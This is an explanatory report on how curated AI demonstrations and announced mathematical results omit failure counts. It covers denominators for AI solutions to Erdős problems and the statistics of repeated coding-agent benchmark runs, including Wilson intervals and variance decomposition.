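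Viewers need to know how many attempts succeeded as well as how many were made, as the unicorn story shows. "10 tries" could mean that the staff chose the best of ten, of which several may have been good. For the two imaginary models, that reading gives the odds of 5.5 to 1 in the table. But the label could also mean that nine tries failed and the tenth worked. A model with a 90% success rate would almost never fail nine times in a row, so on this reading the odds are more than 18 million to 1 in favour of "weak". OpenAI's estimate of 50% for familiar topics suggests that GPT-2 fell between the two models.

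### Why a hard success raises expectations for easy tasks

The calculation so far covers a single task, but viewers of a demonstration mostly want to use the model for other tasks, so they have to generalize. Experiments suggest that they generalize much as they would about a person.

When a person solves a hard problem, that is good evidence that they can solve easier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong mathematics students solve a certain hard problem 60% of the time and an easy one 98% of the time, while weak students solve them 5% and 80% of the time. Seeing a student solve the hard problem multiplies the odds that the student is strong by 12, while seeing the same student solve the easy one multiplies them by only about 1.2. A student who has just solved the hard problem will therefore very probably solve the easy one too. This reasoning relies on problems having roughly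 the same order of difficulty for everyone. The order can be quite different for a model, and then its success on a task that people find hard is weak evidence that it can do the tasks they find easy.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply this reasoning to AI anyway. They gave 414 problems from an international school mathematics test to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and people 67%, but ChatGPT's results were not correlated with how hard the problems were for people. The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers expected it to do worse on problems that were harder for people, getting about 90% of the easiest right and about 65% of the hardest. They therefore overestimated it on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones.

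In the next step, 809 participants saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and could then revise their prediction for another. The harder the problem it had solved, the more their confidence rose, by an estimated 0.16 percentage points for each point of difficulty (the share of people who get the problem wrong). Between the experiment's easy and hard problems, that is about 13 points of extra confidence. After a failure, difficulty had about half as strong an effect. The prediction was always for a hard problem, though, so this step doesn't directly test what people expect on easy tasks after seeing ChatGPT solve a hard one.

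A second experiment comes closer. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and after each decision they saw whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on all problems, while humans were right 23% of the time on the problems that were hard for people and 78% of the time on the easy ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both hard and easy problems, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box". The groups were small, with 59 and 58 people, and Dreyfuss and Raux had chosen the success rates to make this mistake likely. Still, the participants had seen dozens of results, many more than most viewers of a demonstration see.

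Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, covered a wider range of subjects, with questions from 79 tasks including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements. For most random pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate, so seeing a model get one thing right doesn't lead them to expect it to get everything right. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, has little effect on what they expect in arithmetic.

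When people did generalize, they were often wrong. The open model Llama-2 70B followed players' changing positions in a football puzzle. Participants who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it failed. The model also worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model on the survey answers to predict people's beliefs, and used it to score eight larger models by how well their results matched what people would expect. For users willing to rely on a model when they thought it had at least a 50% chance of being right, GPT-4 had the best score. For users who demanded 99% confidence, it had the worst, because people who had seen it do well became too sure of it. The differences at 99% were small (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model), and all the models are now old.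 The argument behind the comparison still applies. A model that is better on every question can produce more errors in use if its successes encourage people to give it questions it can't answer.

The predictions also suggest that people are more likely to change a belief after a wrong answer (an estimated 46% chance) than after a right one (32%). Seeing errors should therefore protect users from overconfidence, but a hand-picked demonstration leaves out the errors.

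Two other studies broadly support these findings. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of the choices made by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, were closer to the average human choice than to the model's actual choices.

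*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides the best counter-evidence. In the study, 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a prize of 50 cents if it succeeded. If people judge AI as they judge other people, errors on simple diagrams should have lowered the bids more. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

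More errors lowered bids, but by less than one might expect, even though participants saw a complete record of ten attempts. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep the same success rate, and cared only about the average payoff, would have paid up to 45 cents and 25 cents. The participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may reasonably have expected a different rate.

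### Whether experience corrects the impression

The false impression a demonstration leaves can last. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants completed ten trials of each task and learned after each trial whether the assistant had been right. Their beliefs moved in the correct direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. Someone who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the assistant also began the next with 3 to 4 points more, even though the tasks were quite different.

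*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, qualifies the first finding. It reports that 67.3% of stated beliefs didn't change after a trial, while those that did moved by nearly the full amount on average. So the typical participant mostly left the number alone and sometimes moved it properly, rather than making a steady series of half-sized corrections. Some may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to change the number. Either way, an inflated first impression could survive several failures.

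Using a model can even make people worse at judging how much time it saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people in total. Participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved 7.5. After using it, they misjudged the saving by more than before.

None of these experiments showed people a clip picked from hundreds and compared viewers who knew about the other clips with viewers who didn't. That experiment would be easy to run and would settle how much disclosure helps. For now, the claim that curated demonstrations mislead viewers rests on the arithmetic and on what people do after seeing ordinary successes. Together, these seem convincing to me as evidence that viewers are misled, but they give little indication of how much.

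### What the best result proves

Showing the best result makes sense when the question is whether a model can do something at all, because one genuine success answers it regardless of the number of failures. A mathematical proof, for example, is correct however many attempts came before it.

In December 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed robots performing household tasks from a challenge that Benjie Holson had proposed, with bronze, silver and gold levels in five categories. The robots completed gold-level tasks in three categories and silver-level tasks in the other two. Holson had expected some of the tasks, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, to need force sensors, but the robots did them with cameras alone. In an interview for Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible.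 His conclusion would have been right even if the robot had failed with the key 49 times first, because one success is enough to show that a task is possible.

Physical Intelligence also wrote that it had not done everything it could to raise the success rate, and that the robots' performance was "often not consistent". But according to the interview's headline, the robots beat the test "in months", and a reader who sees only the headline would expect a robot that can handle the peanut butter reliably.

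A demonstration proves that a model can do something even once only if the model did it without help. *Air Head* proves that three people with Sora and editing software could make a charming film in about two weeks. Viewers saw a pan from a pair of jeans to a balloon, but the film doesn't prove that Sora could produce that shot by itself.

### What makers should disclose

A fair caption would give the number of attempts at the task shown, the number that met the same standard, and any changes made by hand. For the Kalshi advertisement, "15 usable clips from about 350" would give the first two. The caption belongs next to the demonstration, because few viewers will look for a separate making-of video or an interview in a trade magazine.

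Makers also choose which tasks to show, and a count of attempts doesn't reveal this. The imaginary model described earlier always solves 2 tasks in 100 and never solves the others. Its maker could show only those two, truthfully label both "first try", and mislead viewers about the other 98. The caption should also state how many tasks the maker tried and dropped. It is better still if someone else chooses the tasks. For The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026), reporters asked leading video platforms for particular dances, and none of the videos showed the dance requested. This doesn't prove the platforms can never produce a requested dance, but it is more useful to someone who wants a dance video than a reel of the platforms' best work.

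Companies that find this record-keeping tedious can instead run the same task once more after choosing the best result, and publish both results whether or not the extra run succeeds. A success on the extra run favours "strong" by the full 45 to 1, however many attempts came before. For Sora in 2024, the extra run would have taken 10 to 20 minutes of rendering.

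## Open mathematical problems and the missing denominator

Research mathematics suits a model that rarely succeeds, since one correct proof is enough. But when a company announces that its model has solved an open problem, readers seldom learn the denominator of the success rate, which is the total number of problems and attempts, including failures. A few research teams have supplied a denominator by running a model on a list of open problems and publishing the failures too.

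Most of these lists come from Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician who left behind more than a thousand questions, some famous and others mentioned once and forgotten. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website since 2023. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) explains that "open" on this site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten "open" problems whose solutions were already in the literature.

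In January 2026, AI systems produced the first solution that mathematicians recognized as both new and the work of AI alone. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January that Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, had solved one version of problem 728, though it wasn't clear that Erdős had meant that version. Two days later, Aristotle used an answer from GPT-5.2 Pro to produce a proof that fully resolved the problem. A search found no earlier human solution. The same two systems found a counterexample for problem 397, but that problem turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

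By March, AI tools had helped to solve about fifty of the site's problems. The mathematician Terence Tao said in an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that almost all fifty had attracted practically no earlier research. In systematic studies, he said, an AI tool's success rate on any given problem is "maybe 1% or 2%". But people can run the tools on a huge number of problems and "just pick the winners", which look amazing on social media. Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem on the site. They had produced minor observations and some solutions already in print, but no further solution by AI alone.

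Later in 2026, Tao returned to the subject in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote his summary: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Surveys of announced results therefore can't show how often attempts fail. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 open problems that people say they have resolved with AI, 14 of them Erdős problems, and warns that the list is not a definitive count even of the successes.

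### What happened when researchers tried whole lists

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical English. An AI checking step kept 212 answers as possibly correct, and mathematicians were able to grade 200 of them. Feng and colleagues report that 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 solved a faulty or misread version of the problem, often a trivial one.

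Thirteen out of 700 is 1.9%, which fits Tao's figure, but only five of the 13 solutions were new, or 0.7% of the list. The other eight problems already had published solutions. Aletheia found five of those solutions in the literature and worked out its own arguments for the other three problems, and the researchers later found that those three had been solved before. Of the five new solutions, three settled only one part of a problem with several parts. The other two solved the whole problem, though one followed immediately from published results.

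The denominator has faults too. The 700 problems included some that were already solved and some whose wording made them too easy. Nobody graded the 488 answers that the AI checking step rejected, so they may include a few correct proofs. Most of the first human graders worked quickly and were not experts in the relevant field. The count of new solutions fell from nine to five as the researchers and outside experts searched the literature, which took them longer than checking the mathematics.

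A second Google DeepMind team avoided the grading problem by having its system, AlphaProof Nexus, write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran the system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and staff had translated into Lean. It worked on each for up to 3,000 episodes. Later episodes could build on earlier drafts, so the whole search counts as one attempt. The system resolved nine statements, or 2.5%. When it failed, it had often moved the entire difficulty into one unproved step or relied on "known" theorems that don't exist. Lean rejects both faults, which a hurried human reader might miss.

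Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to seven numbered problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four. Some of the remaining statements were parts or weaker variants of problems that are still open.

The same system did much better on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number patterns, proving 44 out of 492 (9%). But according to *OEIS Open* (2026), the team had asked Gemini to pick conjectures that were not famous and looked suitable for automated proof. Nearly half of them have catalogue entries with no links or references, so mathematicians had probably paid them little attention.

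Success rates are higher still when someone has already found a short proof. For the First Proof challenge in February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026), and experts judged about five of its answers correct.

Bloom had criticized using his site as a benchmark because the problems vary so much in difficulty and in how hard anyone has tried to solve them. So when he and Tom Adamczewski of the research organization Epoch AI made *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose the problems that seemed hardest and most interesting. A human who solved any of them should be able to publish the result in a high-level journal. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures, all still open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to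 prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, for a score of 3%. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none. (Two successes are too few to fix the rate precisely.)

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, also called h1, that keeps a model working on a Lean proof until a checker accepts it or the money runs out. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system resolved 8 of 236 open conjectures. These came from the same public collection that Tsoukalas and colleagues had used, but this time they included many that Erdős didn't pose.

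| Sweep | Problems attempted | New results |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 listed as open | 5 (0.7%), 3 of them partial |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 statements available in Lean | 9 (2.5%) |
| Moalla and colleagues | 236 open conjectures available in Lean | 8 (3.4%) |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra | 68 chosen for difficulty and interest | 2 (2.9%) |

The percentages are similar, but GPT-6 Astra's results are more significant. Feng and colleagues wrote that none of their five new solutions would make a research paper on its own, while a good journal would have published either of GPT-6 Astra's two solutions if a human had written it.

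### Two meanings of "2%"

A model that solves 2% of the problems in a sweep may solve a few problems reliably and the rest never, like the imaginary model B at the start of this report. Or it may solve every problem once in fifty attempts, like model A. One attempt per problem can't distinguish the two. Tao's remark about "any given problem" sounds like model A. But in the same interview he compared the tools to machines that jump two metres high in a dark mountain range, where some walls are low and others are a mile high. Such a machine clears the low walls and never the high ones, which matches model B.

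Repeated attempts can separate the two. Adamczewski and Bloom ran some with GPT-6 Astra, but less systematically than the benchmark, because the budgets and the agent's set-up varied.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others together | 0 of 172 |

GPT-6 Astra resolved the two conjectures behind the 3% score, #74 and #126, on every attempt, so these results were not luck. On a first reading, its six disproofs of #74 use three distinct arguments, as do its four proofs of #126. The score is low only because the list includes many other problems that the model did not resolve.

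Erdős posed Conjecture #1 in 1931 and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős believed that the largest member of such a set of n numbers could never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists, but only in two of its four attempts. At that rate, an evaluator who made one attempt would have had an even chance of missing the proof.

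The model succeeded twice in 178 attempts at 58 conjectures, once on #548 and once on #571. These results don't establish that the other 56 conjectures are out of reach. If the per-attempt success rate were 2% for all 58, two or fewer successes would occur about 31% of the time, so the data are compatible with that rate too. Counting only the 56 conjectures without a success makes a 2% rate look unlikely, because there would be only a 3% chance of no success in 172 attempts. But that calculation leaves out #548 and #571 because an attempt at each succeeded.

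If all 58 problems have a 2% success rate per attempt, fifty independent attempts at each would resolve about 37 of them on average. If the model can solve only #548 and #571, the same attempts would resolve two. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for those attempts.

We have clearer evidence of a problem that a system can solve but rarely does. Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested a basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, without the specialized prover and the shared store of drafts, on the problems that the full version had solved. Moalla and colleagues compare results for six of these problems, all obtained with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The basic agent's average success rate was 36% with one attempt (pass@1), 63% with three and 82% with ten.

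On problem 125, however, the basic agent's pass@10 was only 10%. If the attempts were independent, the per-attempt success rate p satisfies

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.10,

which gives p of about 1%. A sweep that ran the basic agent once would list problem 125 as unsolved 99 times in 100, even though the agent can solve it. The other five problems average about 43% on one attempt and 96% on ten. If all six had the average pass@1 of 36%, ten attempts would solve nearly 99% of them instead of 82%, and the shortfall comes mostly from problem 125.

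With the same language model, the full version of AlphaProof Nexus solves problem 125 on half of its attempts. So the 1% success rate applies to a particular combination of model and tools, and better tools raised it fiftyfold. h1 also failed on this problem in all 16 attempts, but because the Lean software timed out, those failures are weak evidence about whether the model could find the proof.

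The length of an attempt matters as well. On the other five problems, a single h1 attempt reached a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, including failures. Three shorter attempts at each problem reached the same rate for $202. With much larger budgets, repeated attempts eventually reached higher rates. Instructions also made a large difference. One attempt with detailed instructions, which among other things told the model not to give up just because a problem was open, did better than six with one-line instructions. A mathematician whose first attempt fails therefore has reason to try a longer attempt or better instructions before paying to repeat the same attempt 49 times.

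### What a proof costs when failures count

The cost of a success should include the money spent on failed attempts. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra's two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. But 68 attempts at $300 each come to about $20,000, so Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a resolution at roughly $10,000. They suggest this may be modest for an important open problem, which seems fair if the alternative is months of a mathematician's time.

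The estimate is rougher than it looks, because OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices. Adamczewski and Bloom used an older model's rates, but the real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 used $545 to $572 of computing. The model also resolved #1, at a cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that success out of the score because it exceeded the budget. Counting all three resolutions and everything the run used, each resolution cost a little over $12,000.

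Resolving problems beyond the easiest ones costs more. All the attempts, including repeats, cost over $220,000 and resolved five conjectures, about $44,000 each. Most of the money went to conjectures the model never resolved.

Tsoukalas and colleagues give a much lower figure, "a few hundred dollars" per problem, for their nine Erdős results. If each of the 353 searches cost $300, the total comes to about $11,800 per success, which is close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Failed searches probably cost more than successful ones, because they continued until they reached the limit.

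Researchers sometimes report the average cost of only the successful searches. Moalla and colleagues show with an invented example how this can mislead. Suppose an attempt succeeds at a cost of $1 with probability 0.8, succeeds at $100 with probability 0.1, and fails at $100 with probability 0.1. The average successful attempt costs $12. But the average across all attempts is $20.80, and 90% of them succeed, so getting one success costs about $23 on average. If only one attempt in fifty succeeded, the average cost of a successful attempt would leave out almost all the spending.

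### Why a checked proof is worth having anyway

A mathematician can reasonably reply that none of this affects the value of the proof. Once Lean has accepted a proof of the right statement, anyone can use the theorem without running the model again, so the model's failure rate doesn't affect them. Failed attempts take up the solver's time and money but don't harm the reader, whereas a customer-service agent's failures affect customers.

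Human mathematics works in much the same way, since journals don't ask authors how many approaches they abandoned. In his interview with Patel, Tao said that the astronomer Johannes Kepler must have gone through many ideas that didn't fit, and probably never published a lot of them. Kepler's laws are respected regardless of how many failed ideas he left out.

A low success rate can also be productive because a model can attempt far more problems than a person can. Human experts study a few problems in depth, and none has time for a thousand neglected ones. A model that solves 2% of those thousand produces twenty solutions. Tao thought mathematicians should create many more broad collections of problems to take advantage of this breadth.

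I find this reply convincing for proofs in Lean but less so for proofs in English, because somebody has to read those. The mathematicians who checked Aletheia's output graded 200 answers to find 13 that addressed the intended problem. That is about 15 answers for each of the 13, and 40 for each of the five new results. Feng and colleagues complain that claims about AI speeding up science often leave out the time spent checking wrong answers and searching for earlier solutions. When a company publishes hundreds of English proofs and many of them are wrong, readers have to do part of that checking.

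Even Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement it is given. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this check doesn't show whether the statement expresses the intended problem or whether the result is new. Moalla and colleagues' system produced a short "disproof" of a version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of spaces, because the Lean translation had omitted a condition. Experts therefore still have to check the statement, but for most problems it is far shorter than the proof.

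The reply also leaves open how well the tools will do on the next problem. Tao expected AI to solve some prestigious problems and get a lot of publicity, and mathematicians to then try the same tools on their own favourite problems and experience the 1% to 2% success rate. The value of somebody else's proof doesn't help these mathematicians, who need to know how often the tools succeed on problems like theirs and how much time and money a failed attempt takes.

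### The attempts behind the famous results of 2026

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Shurui Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that nine mathematicians verified the argument and that many consider it worthy of a top journal. Days later, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Others verified it with a proof checker within a day.

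Adamczewski and Bloom call results like these impressive but note that outsiders can't calculate a success rate from them, because the companies don't disclose all the problems they tried. The second disproof of the unit distance conjecture is a small clue about that rate, because it makes it less likely that the first was a fluke.

In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems by an internal version of Astra. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it put the cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 per problem. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without success. (He took the $2,000 to be the cost of each problem.)

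A month later, *FrontierMath Erdős* showed how much this omission can matter. Successful attempts by a pre-release version of Astra also cost a little over $200 each, but with the failures included, each success cost about $10,000. If OpenAI's model had failed as often in its own search, the ten solutions would have cost about $100,000. The problems were different, so this is only an illustration, but the published $2,000 is consistent with a total that high.

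In September, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. Moalla and colleagues mention that about 10,000 agents worked on this for 88 hours, or roughly 100 years of agent time. The agents exchanged millions of messages, so their work counts as one attempt rather than 10,000, and the number of agents measures the effort that went into it. The group's chance of succeeding again is unknown.

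OpenAI did give a denominator in October, when it released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. Liu reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Neither 722 out of 4,000 (18%) nor 372 out of 4,000 (9%) is a success rate, because one problem can lead to several manuscripts and about half of the manuscripts were unverified when OpenAI released them. Within days, the company withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

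Liu also reports that an AI proof-checking system found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Liu helps to develop such systems, and the 11 may not be typical of the whole release, but readers still have to treat the unverified manuscripts as candidate proofs. The release is still more informative than a list of ten successes, because once mathematicians have checked the manuscripts, they can work out how many of the 4,000 problems the model solved.

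On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude, and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. The same day, he and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds with no outside force. It is hard to define an attempt in such a collaboration, because the mathematician may ask hundreds of questions, drop an approach and return to it a week later, and each answer influences the next question. A project's total cost and the number of similar projects that failed would be more informative than a count of runs.

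Tao's 1% to 2% described the models of early 2026, and it would be a mistake to apply it to those at the end of the year. When he gave the figure in March, solutions by AI alone had stopped appearing, and most of the existing ones were to questions that hardly anyone had studied. Two months later, an AI model disproved one of the best-known conjectures in geometry. Tao had said that the next big advance in the models might let them solve a few more problems.

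Bloom had chosen much harder problems, so GPT-6 Astra's 3% doesn't mean that little had changed, either. Any list of open problems also gets harder as models improve, because the problems they solve drop off it. The success rate on a benchmark that replaces solved problems with open ones could stay at 2% for years while models solved harder and harder problems.

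## Repeated runs of coding agents: how uncertain a measured rate is

An attempt at an open mathematical problem can cost hundreds of dollars, so few people repeat one often enough to measure its success rate well. Coding agents are cheaper to run, and several research teams have repeatedly run the same agent on the same tasks to see how much its score varies.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, tested three publicly downloadable models on the 500 GitHub issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training as a coding agent) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it: the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. The researchers ran each combination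 of model and scaffold over all 500 tasks ten times at the temperature the model's makers recommend and ten times at zero, for 60,000 attempts in total.

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature zero had the widest range, from 60.6% to 66.6%. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one run's score and the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the standard deviation for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold.

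The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first difference came at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. In one example, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about an issue in the web framework Django in two runs, then proposed to "search for" the relevant class in one and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and succeeded. A single example doesn't prove that the choice of verb decided the outcome.

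A gain of two or three points between single runs may be due to chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by at least two points about 35% of the time and by at least three points about 16% of the time. A developer who changes an agent, runs it once and sees its score rise from 31% to 33% therefore has little evidence that the change helped. By contrast, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% in nano-agent at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at a temperature of zero, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

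Scores on smaller benchmarks are noisier. With the same mix of task difficulty, scores on a 66-task benchmark would have a standard deviation of about four points instead of 1.5.

A model's total score can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one mid-range model on 32 coding scenarios. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the model passed in some runs and failed in others on 16 of the 32 scenarios. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two runs of a web-development agent at temperature zero had different outcomes on 113 of 980 tasks. When about as many tasks flip from fail to pass as from pass to fail, the total barely changes, but a user who cares about one of those tasks will notice the difference.

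### What one success in fifty attempts can establish

Suppose an agent attempts a single task fifty times and succeeds once. The measured rate is 2%, but the true per-attempt success rate, p, may be quite different. The simplest textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors (the standard deviation of the estimate) from the measured rate, giving a range from −1.9% to 5.9%. This formula is unsuitable here because a success rate can't be negative.

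The Wilson interval works better for small counts. It tries every possible value of p and keeps those that would make the observed result unsurprising. For n attempts, a candidate p implies a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and the interval includes p if the measured rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With p = 10.5% and fifty attempts, the standard error is 4.3 points, so a measured 2% is just inside the limit. At the other end, the limit is about 0.4%. In repeated experiments, intervals like this contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

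A user would have very different experiences at the two ends of this range. At a success rate of 10.5%, a success takes about ten attempts on average, and fifty attempts are almost certain to include one. At 0.4%, a success takes over 250 attempts on average, and fifty attempts include one less than a fifth of the time. The lower end also depends on the method used to calculate it, and a more cautious method that uses exact probabilities puts it at 0.05%.

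More attempts narrow the range, but slowly.

| Successes and attempts | 95% Wilson interval for p |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| 2 in 100 | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 10 in 500 | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| 20 in 1,000 | 1.3% to 3.1% |

If all fifty attempts fail, the measured rate is zero and so is the standard error that the simple formula produces. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, this doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. To find the highest rate that fifty failures still allow, look for the p at which they would happen only 5% of the time:

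(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 5.8%.

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for this calculation. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, which is 6% for fifty attempts. Ruling out a success rate of 2% takes about 150 failures in a row. By the same rule, an agent that has succeeded fifty times without a failure may still fail on about 6% of attempts.

### More attempts or more tasks

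The table applies to one task. A benchmark score has a second source of uncertainty, because someone had to choose the tasks and a different selection would have produced a different score. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two. If a benchmark has M tasks and each gets N independent attempts, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

B/M + W/(M × N).

B measures how much difficulty varies between tasks, and W, the average of p(1 − p), measures the randomness of single attempts. Adding attempts per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

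If an agent attempts each of 20 tasks once, and the tasks' success rates are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the standard error of its average success rate is 11.2 percentage points. Twenty attempts per task reduce it to 6.8 points, and more attempts cannot bring it below 6.5. Spreading the same 400 attempts over 400 different tasks would reduce it to 2.5. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of this example, the correct estimate of the standard error was 7.3 points, but an analyst who treated the 400 attempts at 20 tasks as 400 separate tasks would have reported 2.5.

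The first term matters only for estimating how the agent would do on other tasks. A developer checking whether an agent has improved on this benchmark can ignore it, since both versions face the same tasks. In the KTH figures, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% at its recommended temperature, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. Averaging ten runs cuts the standard error of its score on these 500 tasks from 1.4 points to about 0.4. But if the 500 tasks are treated as a sample from a much larger collection of similar issues, the standard error falls only from about 1.9 points to 1.4.

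This explains why studies seem to disagree about whether repeated runs are worthwhile. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems, so there was little randomness for repeated runs to average out. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The same calculation for Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym gives about 32%. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know how well a score predicts performance on new problems, whereas the KTH researchers wanted to detect improvements on a fixed set. The models in Zhou's study also wrote each program in one go at a low temperature, so their results varied less by chance than those of an agent that takes a long series of steps.

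Zhou and colleagues used intervals that account for the choice of problems, and could not tell which was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends first deciding what a score is supposed to measure, then running the kind of extra evaluation that reduces the relevant uncertainty. Extra evaluation does not help users whose tasks are unlike the benchmark's.

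### Why a recorded pass may not repeat

Some of the passes on a single run are luck, so the agent will usually pass fewer of those tasks the next time.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, and its success rates on them are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It passes about 50, mostly easier tasks but also some hard ones on which it was lucky. On a second run, it passes about 33 of those 50 again, along with about 17 of the tasks it failed the first time, so the total is still about 50. The drop from 50 to 33 on the tasks it passed the first time is an example of regression to the mean.

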